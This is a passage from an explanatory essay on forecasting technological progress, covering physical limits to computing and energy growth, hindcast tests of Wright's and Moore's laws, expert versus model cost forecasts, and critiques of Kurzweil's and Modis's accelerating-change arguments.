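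Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run on reversible steps of this sort. The computer's memory fills up with intermediate results, but it can copy out the answer and then run the calculation backwards to clear them, which roughly doubles the number of steps. In principle, the computer recovers the energy it uses to flip a bit. In practice, some bits will be wrong, and correcting each error uses kT ln 2 of energy.

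IEEE Spectrum's 2017 article *The Future of Computing Depends on Making It Reversible* argues that reversible computing is the only way physics allows general-purpose computing to keep becoming more efficient far into the future. That seems right, but it doesn't mean that anyone can build reversible computers. Markov knew of superconducting circuits that had run below Landauer's minimum, at about 4 kelvin, but saw no sign that they could scale up. He also pointed out that ordinary chips lose 30–60% of their energy in wires and repeaters, where no information is erased, so changing the logic alone would not save that energy.

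Reversible circuits could save energy long before chips approach Landauer's limit. A CMOS circuit discards nearly all its stored charge each time it switches, while a reversible circuit would move the charge gradually and recover most of it. But gradual switching is slower, and Ho and colleagues excluded this approach because they expect it to require a substantial redesign of the hardware. If someone makes it work at scale, their ceiling will no longer apply.

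### How quickly doublings use up a gap

In October 2026 MIT Technology Review put the gap between current computing speed and the theoretical limit at roughly 35 orders of magnitude, according to *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), a summary on the site Newsroom America. A factor of 10³⁵ is about 116 doublings, so at one doubling every two years, computers would reach the limit in about 230 years.

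Energy efficiency has much less room to improve. According to the same article, today's chips are less than six orders of magnitude above Landauer's minimum. In the table, speed doubles every two years and efficiency every 2.7 years, the rate Ho and colleagues cite for efficiency since 2000 (before then, it doubled every 1.5 years). The calculation for Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer starts from the H100's 10¹⁵ operations a second.

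| Limit | Improvement left | Doublings | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, Lloyd's laptop | 10³⁵ | 116 | 233 |
| Speed, Lloyd's ordinary matter | 10²⁵ | 83 | 166 |
| Energy, Landauer's minimum | under 10⁶ | under 20 | under 54 |
| Energy, CMOS ceiling | 207 | 7.7 | 21 |

If the laptop is not turned into pure energy, the limit is ten billion times lower and the trend reaches it 67 years sooner. Starting from the H100 in 2022, the trend reaches the CMOS ceiling around 2043 if the doubling time holds until then. As with the logistic curves earlier, a large error in the ceiling shifts the date only a little. If the ceiling is five times lower or higher, the date becomes about 2037 or 2049.

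In a similar calculation in 2000, Lloyd found that closing a gap of forty orders of magnitude would take 250 years, and called it "highly unlikely" that Moore's Law would last that long. Markov quotes his result as 150 years, alongside another physicist's estimate of 600. The chip industry's roadmap projected that Moore's Law would last 10 to 20 years from about 2014. These figures are compatible because each describes a different obstacle, and growth stops or slows at the first one that engineers can't get past.

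The limit on CMOS efficiency also limits how far the cost of computing can fall. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the chip were free, computing on it would cost one-eleventh as much. If it were also 207 times as energy-efficient, the cost would fall by a factor of about 2,300 in total, or about eleven halvings. Any further reduction in the cost of CMOS computing would require cheaper electricity.

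### Murphy's overheated Earth

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California San Diego, applied the same reasoning to energy use. *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math, starts from American energy use, which had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. He lowered the rate to 2.3% to simplify the arithmetic, since energy use then grows tenfold every century. Starting from world energy use of 12 terawatts (TW), he first calculated how long solar power on land could keep up with this growth. The Earth absorbs 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, land covers 28% of the surface, and he assumed that solar panels were 20% efficient. Covering all the land with panels would yield about 7,000 TW, nearly 600 times what the world was using. At 2.3% annual growth, the world would need all of it in less than 280 years.

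Other sources, such as nuclear fusion, could supply more, but then heat becomes the problem. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of it only by radiating it into space. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. The Earth now absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight and has an average surface temperature of about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. If people add P terawatts from sources other than sunlight, and nothing else about the atmosphere changes, the temperature settles at roughly

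T = 288 × (1 + P/122,000)^(1/4)

Murphy repeated the exercise in 2022, when energy use had reached 18 TW, as UC San Diego reports. From that starting point, this simplified formula gives the following:

| Years of 2.3% growth | Energy use (TW) | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 180 | 0.1°C |
| 200 | 1,800 | 1°C |
| 300 | 18,000 | 10°C |
| 400 | 180,000 | 73°C |

Waste heat would hardly matter for the first two centuries. Water at the surface would boil soon after the four-hundredth year, and most of the planet would be uninhabitable well before then. *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, Murphy's dialogue with an economist, reposted by Resilience, points out that capturing and reusing the heat would not help much, because heat that is only slightly warmer than its surroundings can do very little useful work.

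Moving industry off the planet would keep the Earth cool, but at the same growth rate people would need the Sun's entire energy output after 1,300 years and the whole galaxy's after about 2,500.

Murphy called the assumptions "deeply flawed" at the outset because he wanted to show that growth at this rate can't continue. American energy use had already stopped growing exponentially, as a reader pointed out and Murphy acknowledged in an update on Do the Math.

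### Can the economy grow without more energy?

Most economists would accept all this but deny that it has much bearing on economic growth. Noah Smith, an economist with a degree in physics, replied on his blog, Noahpinion, that "long-term" growth in economists' models means a few decades, and that nobody makes plans for the year 2400. Output is also a measure of value, so if people spend more of their time and money in virtual worlds, say, they can become better off year after year on the same supply of energy. Murphy objected that some people would refuse to live like that. Smith answered that total output would still grow even if those people gained nothing.

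Output per unit of energy is the quantity that matters here, because

growth of output ≈ growth of energy use + growth of output per unit of energy

In recent decades, the energy needed for a dollar of output has fallen by about 1.1% a year worldwide. If energy use stopped rising and this improvement continued, the economy could grow by 1.1% a year and double every 63 years. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025), a paper from the University of Chicago, similarly finds that past productivity growth can support economic and population growth of 1.2% a year in total. So the economy could grow for a while without extra energy, but much more slowly than people are used to.

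Murphy argues in *Limits to Economic Growth* (2022) that efficiency gains are limited too. For example, the light produced from a given amount of energy rose about a thousandfold in the 500 years between candles and LEDs. LEDs are already around 30% efficient, so efficiency can rise only threefold more, which would take about 80 years at the historical pace.

He also argues that the price of energy must have a floor. If output kept growing while energy use stayed fixed, energy would become a vanishingly small share of the economy, and somebody could then afford to buy all of it and bring everything else to a halt. Smith thought this plainly wrong, because air is just as indispensable and costs nothing, yet nobody tries to corner the market in it. The comparison is imperfect, since there's more air than anyone wants, while energy under a fixed cap would be scarce. But Smith's general point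 holds, because a buyer who tried to hoard energy would drive up the price he had to pay, so the possibility of hoarding doesn't set a minimum share for energy in the economy.

People still disagree about whether there is a limit to the value they can get from a unit of energy. There clearly is one for light, heat and transport, but there is no obvious physical limit for better films or medicines. Murphy conceded that knowledge and quality of life could keep improving in an economy with constant energy use, although he would call this "development" rather than growth. Smith took this as conceding the whole argument, which is fair if growth is defined as economists define it. Even so, the 2.3% annual growth in energy use has to end within a few centuries.

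### What a ceiling does to a ten-year forecast

If the efficiency of AI chips follows a logistic curve towards the CMOS ceiling, 207 times the level of the H100, it will improve 12-fold in ten years. A forecast that ignores the ceiling and extends the exponential, with its doubling time of 2.7 years, predicts a 13-fold improvement, which is only about 6% too high. After twenty years, the forecast is 170-fold and the curve reaches 93-fold. After thirty years, the forecast is 2,200-fold, about 12 times the 189-fold improvement on the curve.

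The objection that a forecast ignores physical limits is therefore weak for a ten-year forecast but strong for a thirty-year one. If the only limit were the one Lloyd calculated for a laptop, even a forecast covering the next century would stay within it.

Forecasters also can't assume that a trend will continue because its physical limit is remote. When Lloyd published his paper in 2000, computing speed was forty orders of magnitude below the limit set by physics, but processor clock speeds stalled only four years later.

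## How accurate trend extrapolation has been across technologies

Researchers can test trend forecasts by hindcasting, in which they use a technology's record up to a certain year to forecast the later years, then measure the error against the actual data. Since 2013, several groups have done this for dozens of technologies, from transistors to beer. Most of the tests use inflation-adjusted cost per unit, because it is one of the few measures that apply to products as different as memory chips and plastic.

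### Wright's law and Moore's law

In these tests, "Moore's law" has a broader meaning than Moore's observation about chips. It is the hypothesis that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Its main rival is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, described how the cost of an aeroplane fell as the factory built more of them. Wright's law gives the cost of a unit as

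c = B·x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production (the number of units made so far), B is the cost of the first unit and w is a constant. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a w of 0.33 means that costs fall by 20% with every doubling. The resulting graph is known as an experience curve. Wright considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, but later users applied his law to whole industries whose designs were changing too.

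The two laws suggest different causes. If Moore's law is right, costs fall with the calendar, whereas under Wright's law an industry that stops producing also stops improving. But suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially, as e^(gt). Wright's law then becomes

c = B·e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with an annual rate of wg. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law produced the best forecasts. Moore's law was close behind, though the gap widened slightly at long horizons. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison, because its extra variable had let it fit chance patterns in that data that did not recur.

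The near tie follows from Sahal's algebra, because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, and they were larger for forecasts further ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. The expected error was a factor of two either way for 2020 and a factor of about five for 2030.

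### Progress as a random walk

A line on a graph comes without error bars. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, supplied them by treating progress as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. After an unusually expensive year, a forecaster using a fixed trend line expects the cost to return to the line. In this random walk, the shock is permanent, so the next forecast starts from the new, higher cost.

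To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds μτ to the latest value of y. This can go wrong in two ways. Each future year brings a shock, and τ independent shocks have a total variance of K²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate μ by averaging m past yearly changes. That average has a variance of K²/m, and since the forecast multiplies any error in μ by τ, it contributes K²τ²/m. Adding the two gives

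variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when τ = m. When the forecast horizon is longer than the record, uncertainty about the trend adds more variance than future shocks do. With five yearly changes and a twenty-year horizon, trend uncertainty accounts for four-fifths of the variance.

Farmer and Lafond tested trend extrapolation on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted by the formula, which treats yearly shocks as independent, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is apparently because shocks persist, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter θ to account for this correlation and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors. Because they chose θ to fit the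 errors, the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand would be, although the same value had to fit all twenty horizons.

Longer records gave better forecasts, up to at least 16 yearly changes, so fitting only the most recent years had no general advantage. Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. Transistor costs had a drift of −0.50 a year and a K of 0.24, compared with −0.02 and 0.02 for American milk.

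### A forecast for solar panels

Farmer and Lafond applied the model to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 yearly changes they estimated μ at −0.10 and K at 0.15. The central forecast for 2023 is therefore 0.82·e^(−1), or about $0.30. By the simple formula, the variance is

0.15² × (10 + 100/33) = 0.29

and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.54. Two standard deviations are 1.08 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 3, so the 95% range runs from $0.10 to $0.89.

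With correlated shocks, the variance becomes

K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m−1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

and the standard deviation for 2023 rises to 0.73. The table gives the results for several years, in 2013 dollars per watt.

| Year | Central forecast | 95% range, simple formula | 95% range, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.74 | 0.55–1.01 | 0.55–1.01 |
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.24–1.02 | 0.19–1.28 |
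| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.10–0.89 | 0.07–1.29 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.03–0.69 | 0.02–1.18 |

In the last column, the top of the range is less than twice the bottom in 2014 and about sixty times the bottom in 2030. The model gives only about a 5% chance that panels in 2030 would cost as much as in 2013, so a fall in price is fairly safe to predict, but its size is very uncertain. The date at which panels reach a given price is also uncertain. At a drift of 0.10 a year, a standard deviation of 0.73 equals about seven years of progress, so a forecast that panels would reach $0.30 in 2023 could easily have been seven years early or late.

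By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were exporting solar panels at roughly 10 cents a watt, or about 8 cents in 2013 dollars. The central forecast for that year was 27 cents, so prices fell much faster than the trend but stayed within the 95% range. Many manufacturers were losing money at that price, so part of the fall may not last.

### Does knowing future production help?

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) built the same kind of model around Wright's law and tested it on 51 technologies. In this version, the yearly change in the logarithm of cost depends on the yearly change in the logarithm of cumulative production, plus a shock. Each forecast used the production figures that the industry went on to achieve, which gave Wright's law a large advantage that no real forecaster has. Even so, Wright's law was only slightly more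 accurate than Moore's, and when one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

The data on solar panels can't separate the effect of experience from the passage of time, because cumulative production rose almost in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It is a running total, so it smooths out good and bad years. The cost of panels fell by about 23% with each doubling of cumulative production, which means that the logarithm of cost fell by w = 0.38 for each rise of 1 in the logarithm of cumulative production. The logarithm of cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year, so the expected yearly fall in the logarithm of cost is 0.38 × 0.318, or 0.121, which matches the actual average.

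Lafond and colleagues consider Moore's law simpler than Wright's law and nearly as good for forecasts that assume business as usual. Wright's law is more useful to a government deciding whether to subsidise production, but only if experience causes costs to fall. The causation may partly run the other way, since cheaper products sell better.

Researchers continue to extend Wright's law to new fields. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) fits it to the cost of launching a kilogram into space and finds that costs fell by 0.34% for each 1% increase in cumulative payload, or about 21% per doubling. The R² is 0.79 for the whole record and 0.95 since the turn of the century, but these figures describe only the fit to past launches. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It finds that for electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, the same learning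 rate gives materially different cost forecasts depending on how the forecaster assumes experience spreads between designs and regions.

### Simple models against expert judgement

Most official cost forecasts rely on experts, so a trend forecast can be worth using even if it isn't very accurate, as long as the experts do worse. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods on six energy technologies by checking their forecasts against actual costs in 2019. The expert forecasts came from elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of possible costs with probabilities attached. The trend forecasts came from Moore's and Wright's laws, using only data from before the date of the forecast.

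The models' ranges captured the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part. But all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues suspect that new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the models did better partly because they were less pessimistic than the experts at a time when most forecasts were too pessimistic.

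Forecasters also underestimated how fast wind power costs would fall. Quartz reports that Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, compared various 2014 forecasts for offshore wind with later costs and found that costs had fallen much faster than any of them predicted. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that specialists surveyed in 2020 expected future wind costs to be 50% lower than specialists had predicted five years earlier. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) cites recent evidence that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

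Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three, while actual costs were rising. Experts expected nuclear costs to stop rising and the fall in solar and wind costs to slow down, and in both cases they would have done better to take the existing trend more seriously. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts are also overconfident, since actual values too often fall outside the ranges they give.

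Experts are still needed when a technology is too new to have a record, and they may do better when asked different questions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts judge how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each site. Researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for technologies of that type. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs.

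Meng and colleagues found that simple trend extrapolation outperformed experts up to about ten years ahead, the longest horizon they compared. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, actual progress tended to be slower than forecast. The size of this bias is uncertain because fewer records are long enough to test the longer horizons.

### Two trends that stopped

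The official air speed record rose from 204 kilometres an hour in 1913 to 3,530 in 1976, doubling about every 15 years. An American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft set the 1976 record, and no crewed jet has beaten it in the 50 years since. If the trend had continued, the record would now be about 34,000 kilometres an hour, faster than a satellite in low orbit.

Airliners stopped getting faster even earlier. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at roughly the speed of today's airliners. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it used several times as much fuel per passenger as a subsonic airliner, and its noise was one reason few countries wanted it overhead. Engineers knew how to go faster, and a rocket plane had flown at twice the SR-71's speed in 1967. But drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and most passengers preferred a cheaper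 ticket to a shorter flight. A forecaster looking only at the speed record would have seen no sign of this, though the fuel and noise problems were visible well before 1976 to anyone who looked at what each increase in speed required.

The cost of building coal-fired power stations fell for much of the twentieth century, then began to rise around 1980. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, split the cost of coal-fired electricity into its parts, much as Moore did for chips. According to Farmer and Lafond's summary, construction and fuel each make up about 40% of the total. The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without any long-term trend, so cheaper power stations could never have lowered the total by more than construction's share, a limit that extrapolating the total cost alone would have missed.

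### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, underestimated the growth of solar power. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030, which required growth of about 12% a year. Capacity grew by about 40% a year instead and passed 244 gigawatts in 2016. The IEA describes its projections as scenarios based on particular policies, so they are not quite forecasts, and governments did strengthen their support for solar power. But planners and investors used them as forecasts, and the IEA kept assuming in later editions that growth was about to level off.

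The agency's more optimistic scenarios were also cautious. In its 2014 scenario with a high share of renewable energy, solar panels would produce 16% of electricity in 2050, up from 11% in an earlier version. They already produced about 7% in 2024.

Extending the trend would have been wrong too, because it overestimated solar's growth. Farmer and Lafond calculated what would happen if solar energy kept growing at 42.5% a year, its average over the previous thirty years, while total energy use grew at 2.6%. On that path, solar's share of energy use would have risen from 0.22% in 2013 to about 8% in 2024 and 20% by 2027. The actual share in 2024 was around 3%, because solar output grew by about 28% a year after 2013. Growth slowed, as the IEA had expected, but far less than its scenarios assumed.

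Farmer and Lafond warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. This is plausible, since a market can fill up while engineers keep making the product cheaper. A good record in forecasting costs therefore doesn't carry over to forecasts of how many people will use a technology.

### Forecasting the slowdown

Curves with a built-in slowdown might improve forecasts if growth usually slows. Zielonka and Trutnevyte (2025), in *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, tested 72 variants of such models on the spread of solar panels, wind turbines, heat pumps, electric cars and other technologies in 39 countries. They combined six kinds of S-curve with different growth-rate assumptions and lengths of past data, and hindcast the years from 2012 to 2022.

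No variant was best everywhere, but those that used the logistic curve did worst on average. A weighted combination of the models did better than any single one. Zielonka and Trutnevyte checked this combination against data from 2017 to 2022. Actual numbers of solar panels, heat pumps and battery cars still tended to be higher than its central projection, while wind power was close to it and biogas was lower. The researchers did not test a plain exponential, so it is unclear whether ignoring the slowdown would have worked better. The results do fit the earlier finding that fitted ceilings tend to be too low.

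### Which technologies end up in the tests

All these results depend on which technologies researchers could find data for, and the samples favour technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues used every record they could get with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data, which excludes, for example, a product that failed after six years. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published experience curves, which people tend to draw for products that got cheaper, and they warn of a "strong sample bias".

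The sample is also narrow for its size. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of that data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Those records end just before the 1973 oil crisis, which sharply raised the cost of making many of the same chemicals. The databases also mostly track unit cost, so they would have left out aircraft speed however long its record was.

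Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, crude oil and Brazilian ethanol, because their costs had not fallen significantly. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they made the selection using each technology's full record. A forecaster halfway through the record would not have known which technologies to leave out. Their results held when they discarded half of the remaining 53 at random, which shows that the results don't depend on a small group of technologies, but it doesn't correct for the selection because a random half of a favourable sample is still favourable.

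The bias is probably too small to overturn the findings for mature products. Several of the 53 records contain sharp breaks, and the measured errors include the forecasts that missed because of them. The bias is more serious for a young technology with five or ten good years behind it. The published error bars come from technologies that were still improving when their records ended, and nobody can yet tell whether the young technology will keep improving as they did.

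## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Progress in a single technology can stall, as it did with aircraft speeds. Kurzweil argues that information technology as a whole keeps accelerating, because a new technology takes over whenever an old one slows down. He calls this the law of accelerating returns, and set it out in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and expanded it in the book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps the argument and the 2045 date for the singularity, and extends his record of computing prices from a German calculator of 1939 to Google's AI chips of 2023.

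The argument has six steps:

1. Each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and now design them on computers. Improvements multiply, so progress is exponential.
2. People put more money and effort into a technology that is succeeding. The growth rate itself therefore rises exponentially.
3. Any particular technology, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and levels off as engineers exhaust its potential.
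4. When it levels off, researchers look for a replacement, which starts a faster and higher S-curve. The series of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential.
5. Computing has already passed through five such stages since about 1900: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law describes only the fifth, so the trend will outlast it.
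6. The same is true of all information technology. Eventually machines more intelligent than people will design their own successors, and change will become too fast for unenhanced people to follow.

### Does success raise the growth rate?

The 2001 essay turns the first two steps into a model. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, W is knowledge of how to build computers, and N is spending on computation. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing people pay for:

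V = C₁W

dW/dt = C₂NV

C₁ and C₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second and dividing by W gives the growth rate:

(dW/dt)/W = C₁C₂N

With constant spending, growth is exponential. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, and Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth. (The solution he printed has t² in the exponent, which is slower than that, but the equations do lead to a double exponential.)

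The model makes progress far too sensitive to money. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil reports that the chip industry's revenue grew by 18% a year from 1958 to 2002, or about 1,450-fold. Under the model, the growth rate of computing should have risen by the same factor. By his account, computing power per dollar was doubling every two years around 1958, so by 2002 it should have been doubling every twelve hours, or every three days after adjusting for inflation. He reports that it was doubling about once a year. The likely reason for the gap is that discoveries get harder, as they did in chip research.

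The formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century computers accelerates much more gently:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 3 × 10⁹ | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 0.9 |
| 2045 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 0.7 |

Even this formula overestimated growth. In 2023, an H100 performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second and cost $30,000, which is roughly 6 × 10¹³ operations a second for $1,000 after adjusting for inflation since 2001. The formula gives nearly 200 times as much. Cheaper gaming graphics cards offer a few times more per dollar than the H100 but still fall short of the formula. From the formula's level in 2000 to the H100, performance per dollar doubled about every 19 months. Growth continued but slowed, although step two required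 it to speed up.

### Does a run of successors show that another will arrive?

Computing has replaced its basic technology four times. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from an unbroken run of successes, the chance that the next k replacements all arrive is 5/(5 + k). This is 83% for the next one and 50% for the next five, and it approaches zero as k grows. These estimates are too high, because Kurzweil chose computing after it had already succeeded. The aircraft speed record kept rising as designers replaced biplanes with monoplanes and propellers with jets, but it stopped rising in 1976.

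Kurzweil has a better argument than counting. The New York Review of Books quotes his early assurance, based on an analogy with evolution, that another technology would take over from Moore's Law "without missing a beat". By 2005 he had a more specific mechanism, in which research money moves to possible replacements as a technology nears its limit, and one of them is usually already working in a small market. Transistors, for example, were common in portable radios by about 1960, when engineers could no longer usefully shrink vacuum tubes.

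A forecaster can check in advance whether a replacement technology is ready. CMOS was ready in time in the 1980s, but in 2004 nothing was ready to succeed it.

The mechanism has worked outside computing. Kurzweil reported that the cost of reading one letter of DNA fell from about ten dollars in 1990 to a couple of cents in 2004. New methods then cut the cost of a whole human genome from about $9 million in mid-2007 to under $8,000 in early 2012, a much faster decline than the earlier trend. Cheaper sequencing does not necessarily improve medicine, however. Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), which took Kurzweil's appeal to Moore's Law seriously, objected that recent biotechnology had produced nothing with the medical and social impact of penicillin or the Pill.

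### The successor due before 2020

In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's Law to end by 2019, and in 2005 he wrote that its S-curve would end before 2020. He expected three-dimensional molecular computing to take over next as the sixth paradigm, and he considered carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, the most likely material. The company Nantero had already made a wafer with ten billion nanotube junctions, and he thought its design could replace computer memory, flash and disks.

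None of this has happened in commercial computing. In 2019 a group at MIT built a working processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, about six times as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971. Leading processors still use silicon and have tens of billions of transistors.

Kurzweil was partly right about the third dimension. Manufacturers began selling flash memory with stacked cells in 2013 and now make chips with more than 300 layers, and AI processors use stacks of ordinary memory chips. But these products are still made by printing patterns on silicon with light, a technology he had described as a bridge to molecular computing.

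Computing also kept getting cheaper without the sixth paradigm, mainly through specialised chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. This supports Kurzweil's view that the trend is broader than Moore's Law, but it also shows that he was wrong about how the trend would continue. If any source of improvement counts as the next paradigm, his law is as hard to refute as the elastic versions of Moore's Law.

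### How the milestones were chosen

Kurzweil also claims that change in general is accelerating, and supports this with charts of milestones from the origin of life to the computer. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that a central chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book uses data that Modis had collected, and he describes their weaknesses. Only twelve of his fifteen lists of turning points were independent. One came without dates, so he added them, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some sources were weak, such as an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class. Only one list with its own dates covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century.

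Modis grouped the 302 entries into 28 milestones and assumed that all were equally important. He defined importance as the change a milestone introduced multiplied by the time until the next one, so

change = constant / time until the next milestone

Recent milestones lie close together, and in this calculation their spacing is the only evidence that change has accelerated.

The milestones are regularly spaced, with two to four in every power of ten from hundreds of years ago to tens of billions. Modis suggests that this could simply reflect how people remember the past, with more detail for recent events. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and belonged on the list. A scholar in 1500 who remembered the past in this way would have found history speeding up towards 1500.

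Kevin Kelly made a similar objection in "The Singularity Is Always Near", an essay on his site The Technium. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) compared the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside, and said he did not mean a point where growth becomes infinite. His answer clarifies the term, but a list of remembered events is still biased.

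Some of the acceleration is real. Life took billions of years to produce animals, while industry transformed the world in two centuries, and estimates of world output also show faster growth over the long run. But the milestone charts are much too weak to predict when the next milestones will come. When Modis extended the exponential, it put them in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days during 2022, and infinite change less than a year later. The gaps shrink by a constant factor, so the curve is exponential from one milestone to the next but hyperbolic in time. Changes comparable to the invention of printing did not happen every six days in 2022. Modis preferred an S-curve, which put the next milestone in 2033, but many people would now count AI systems that hold conversations and write software as a milestone, and those came years earlier.

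Kurzweil's figures can be misread in a similar way. In his first chapter, he equates the twentieth century's progress with 20 years at the 2000 rate, and expects another 20 years' worth in 14 years and the same again in seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, asks where this leads if taken literally. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years and progress would be infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so progress stays finite. On that assumption, the first four 20-year portions of progress after 2000 take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years.

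### The "knee" of an exponential

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon turns explosive. As Modis notes, an exponential has no such point, because it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale the curve seems to bend, but where it bends depends on the axes. The curve reaches a tenth of its final height 3.3 doubling times before the chart ends. With a one-year doubling time, the bend seems to come in 2001 on a chart that ends in 2005, and in 2041 on one that ends in 2045.

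An exponential curve has a knee only in relation to something outside the curve. In Kurzweil's example, lily pads on a lake double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when the pads cover less than 1% of the water, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. The lake's finite size makes the last doublings dramatic and also stops the growth.

Modis tried to turn the idea against Kurzweil by arguing that growth cannot seriously affect society before it reaches roughly a tenth of its ceiling, so at most a 14-fold increase can follow the knee. This is circular for an unfinished trend, because the ceiling has to be known first. For transistors, he simply assumed that the curve would level off by the late 2020s, and expected less than eightfold growth from the 2012 level. Intel's Poulson processor of that year had 3.1 billion transistors. Each of the two pieces of silicon in Apple's M3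 Ultra has 92 billion, about 30 times as many.

### Modis on cascading S-curves

Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another, but he argues that the whole series forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. In his model, successive curves get larger and last longer until the middle of the large curve, then get smaller and shorter. He therefore thinks the ever shorter technology generations that Kurzweil treats as a sign of acceleration can also be a sign that the larger process is nearing its limit. The two cases differ in the size of each step, which keeps growing in Kurzweil's series but shrinks in the second half of Modis's.

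He also criticises Kurzweil's curve fitting. Kurzweil supported an exponential trend in American economic output with a high R², which is a weak test for the reasons given earlier. Modis compared the fits with chi-square, which adds up the squared gaps between the curve and the data, relative to the expected errors. He got 3,250 for the exponential and 1,112 for an S-curve. A lower value means a closer fit, so the S-curve fitted the past about three times as well.

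Modis's forecasts did not hold up well. He expected growth to slow progressively from 2013, but American output has since grown by roughly 2.5% a year without a steady decline. He took the shorter intervals between versions of Windows after Windows XP as evidence that Windows technology was 69% to 80% exhausted. Microsoft then let more than six years pass between Windows 10 and Windows 11, longer than XP had lasted. He put the ceiling for Internet use at 72% of Americans, but more than 90% are now online. He also expected use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% for a time, but about two-thirds of the world's people are now online.

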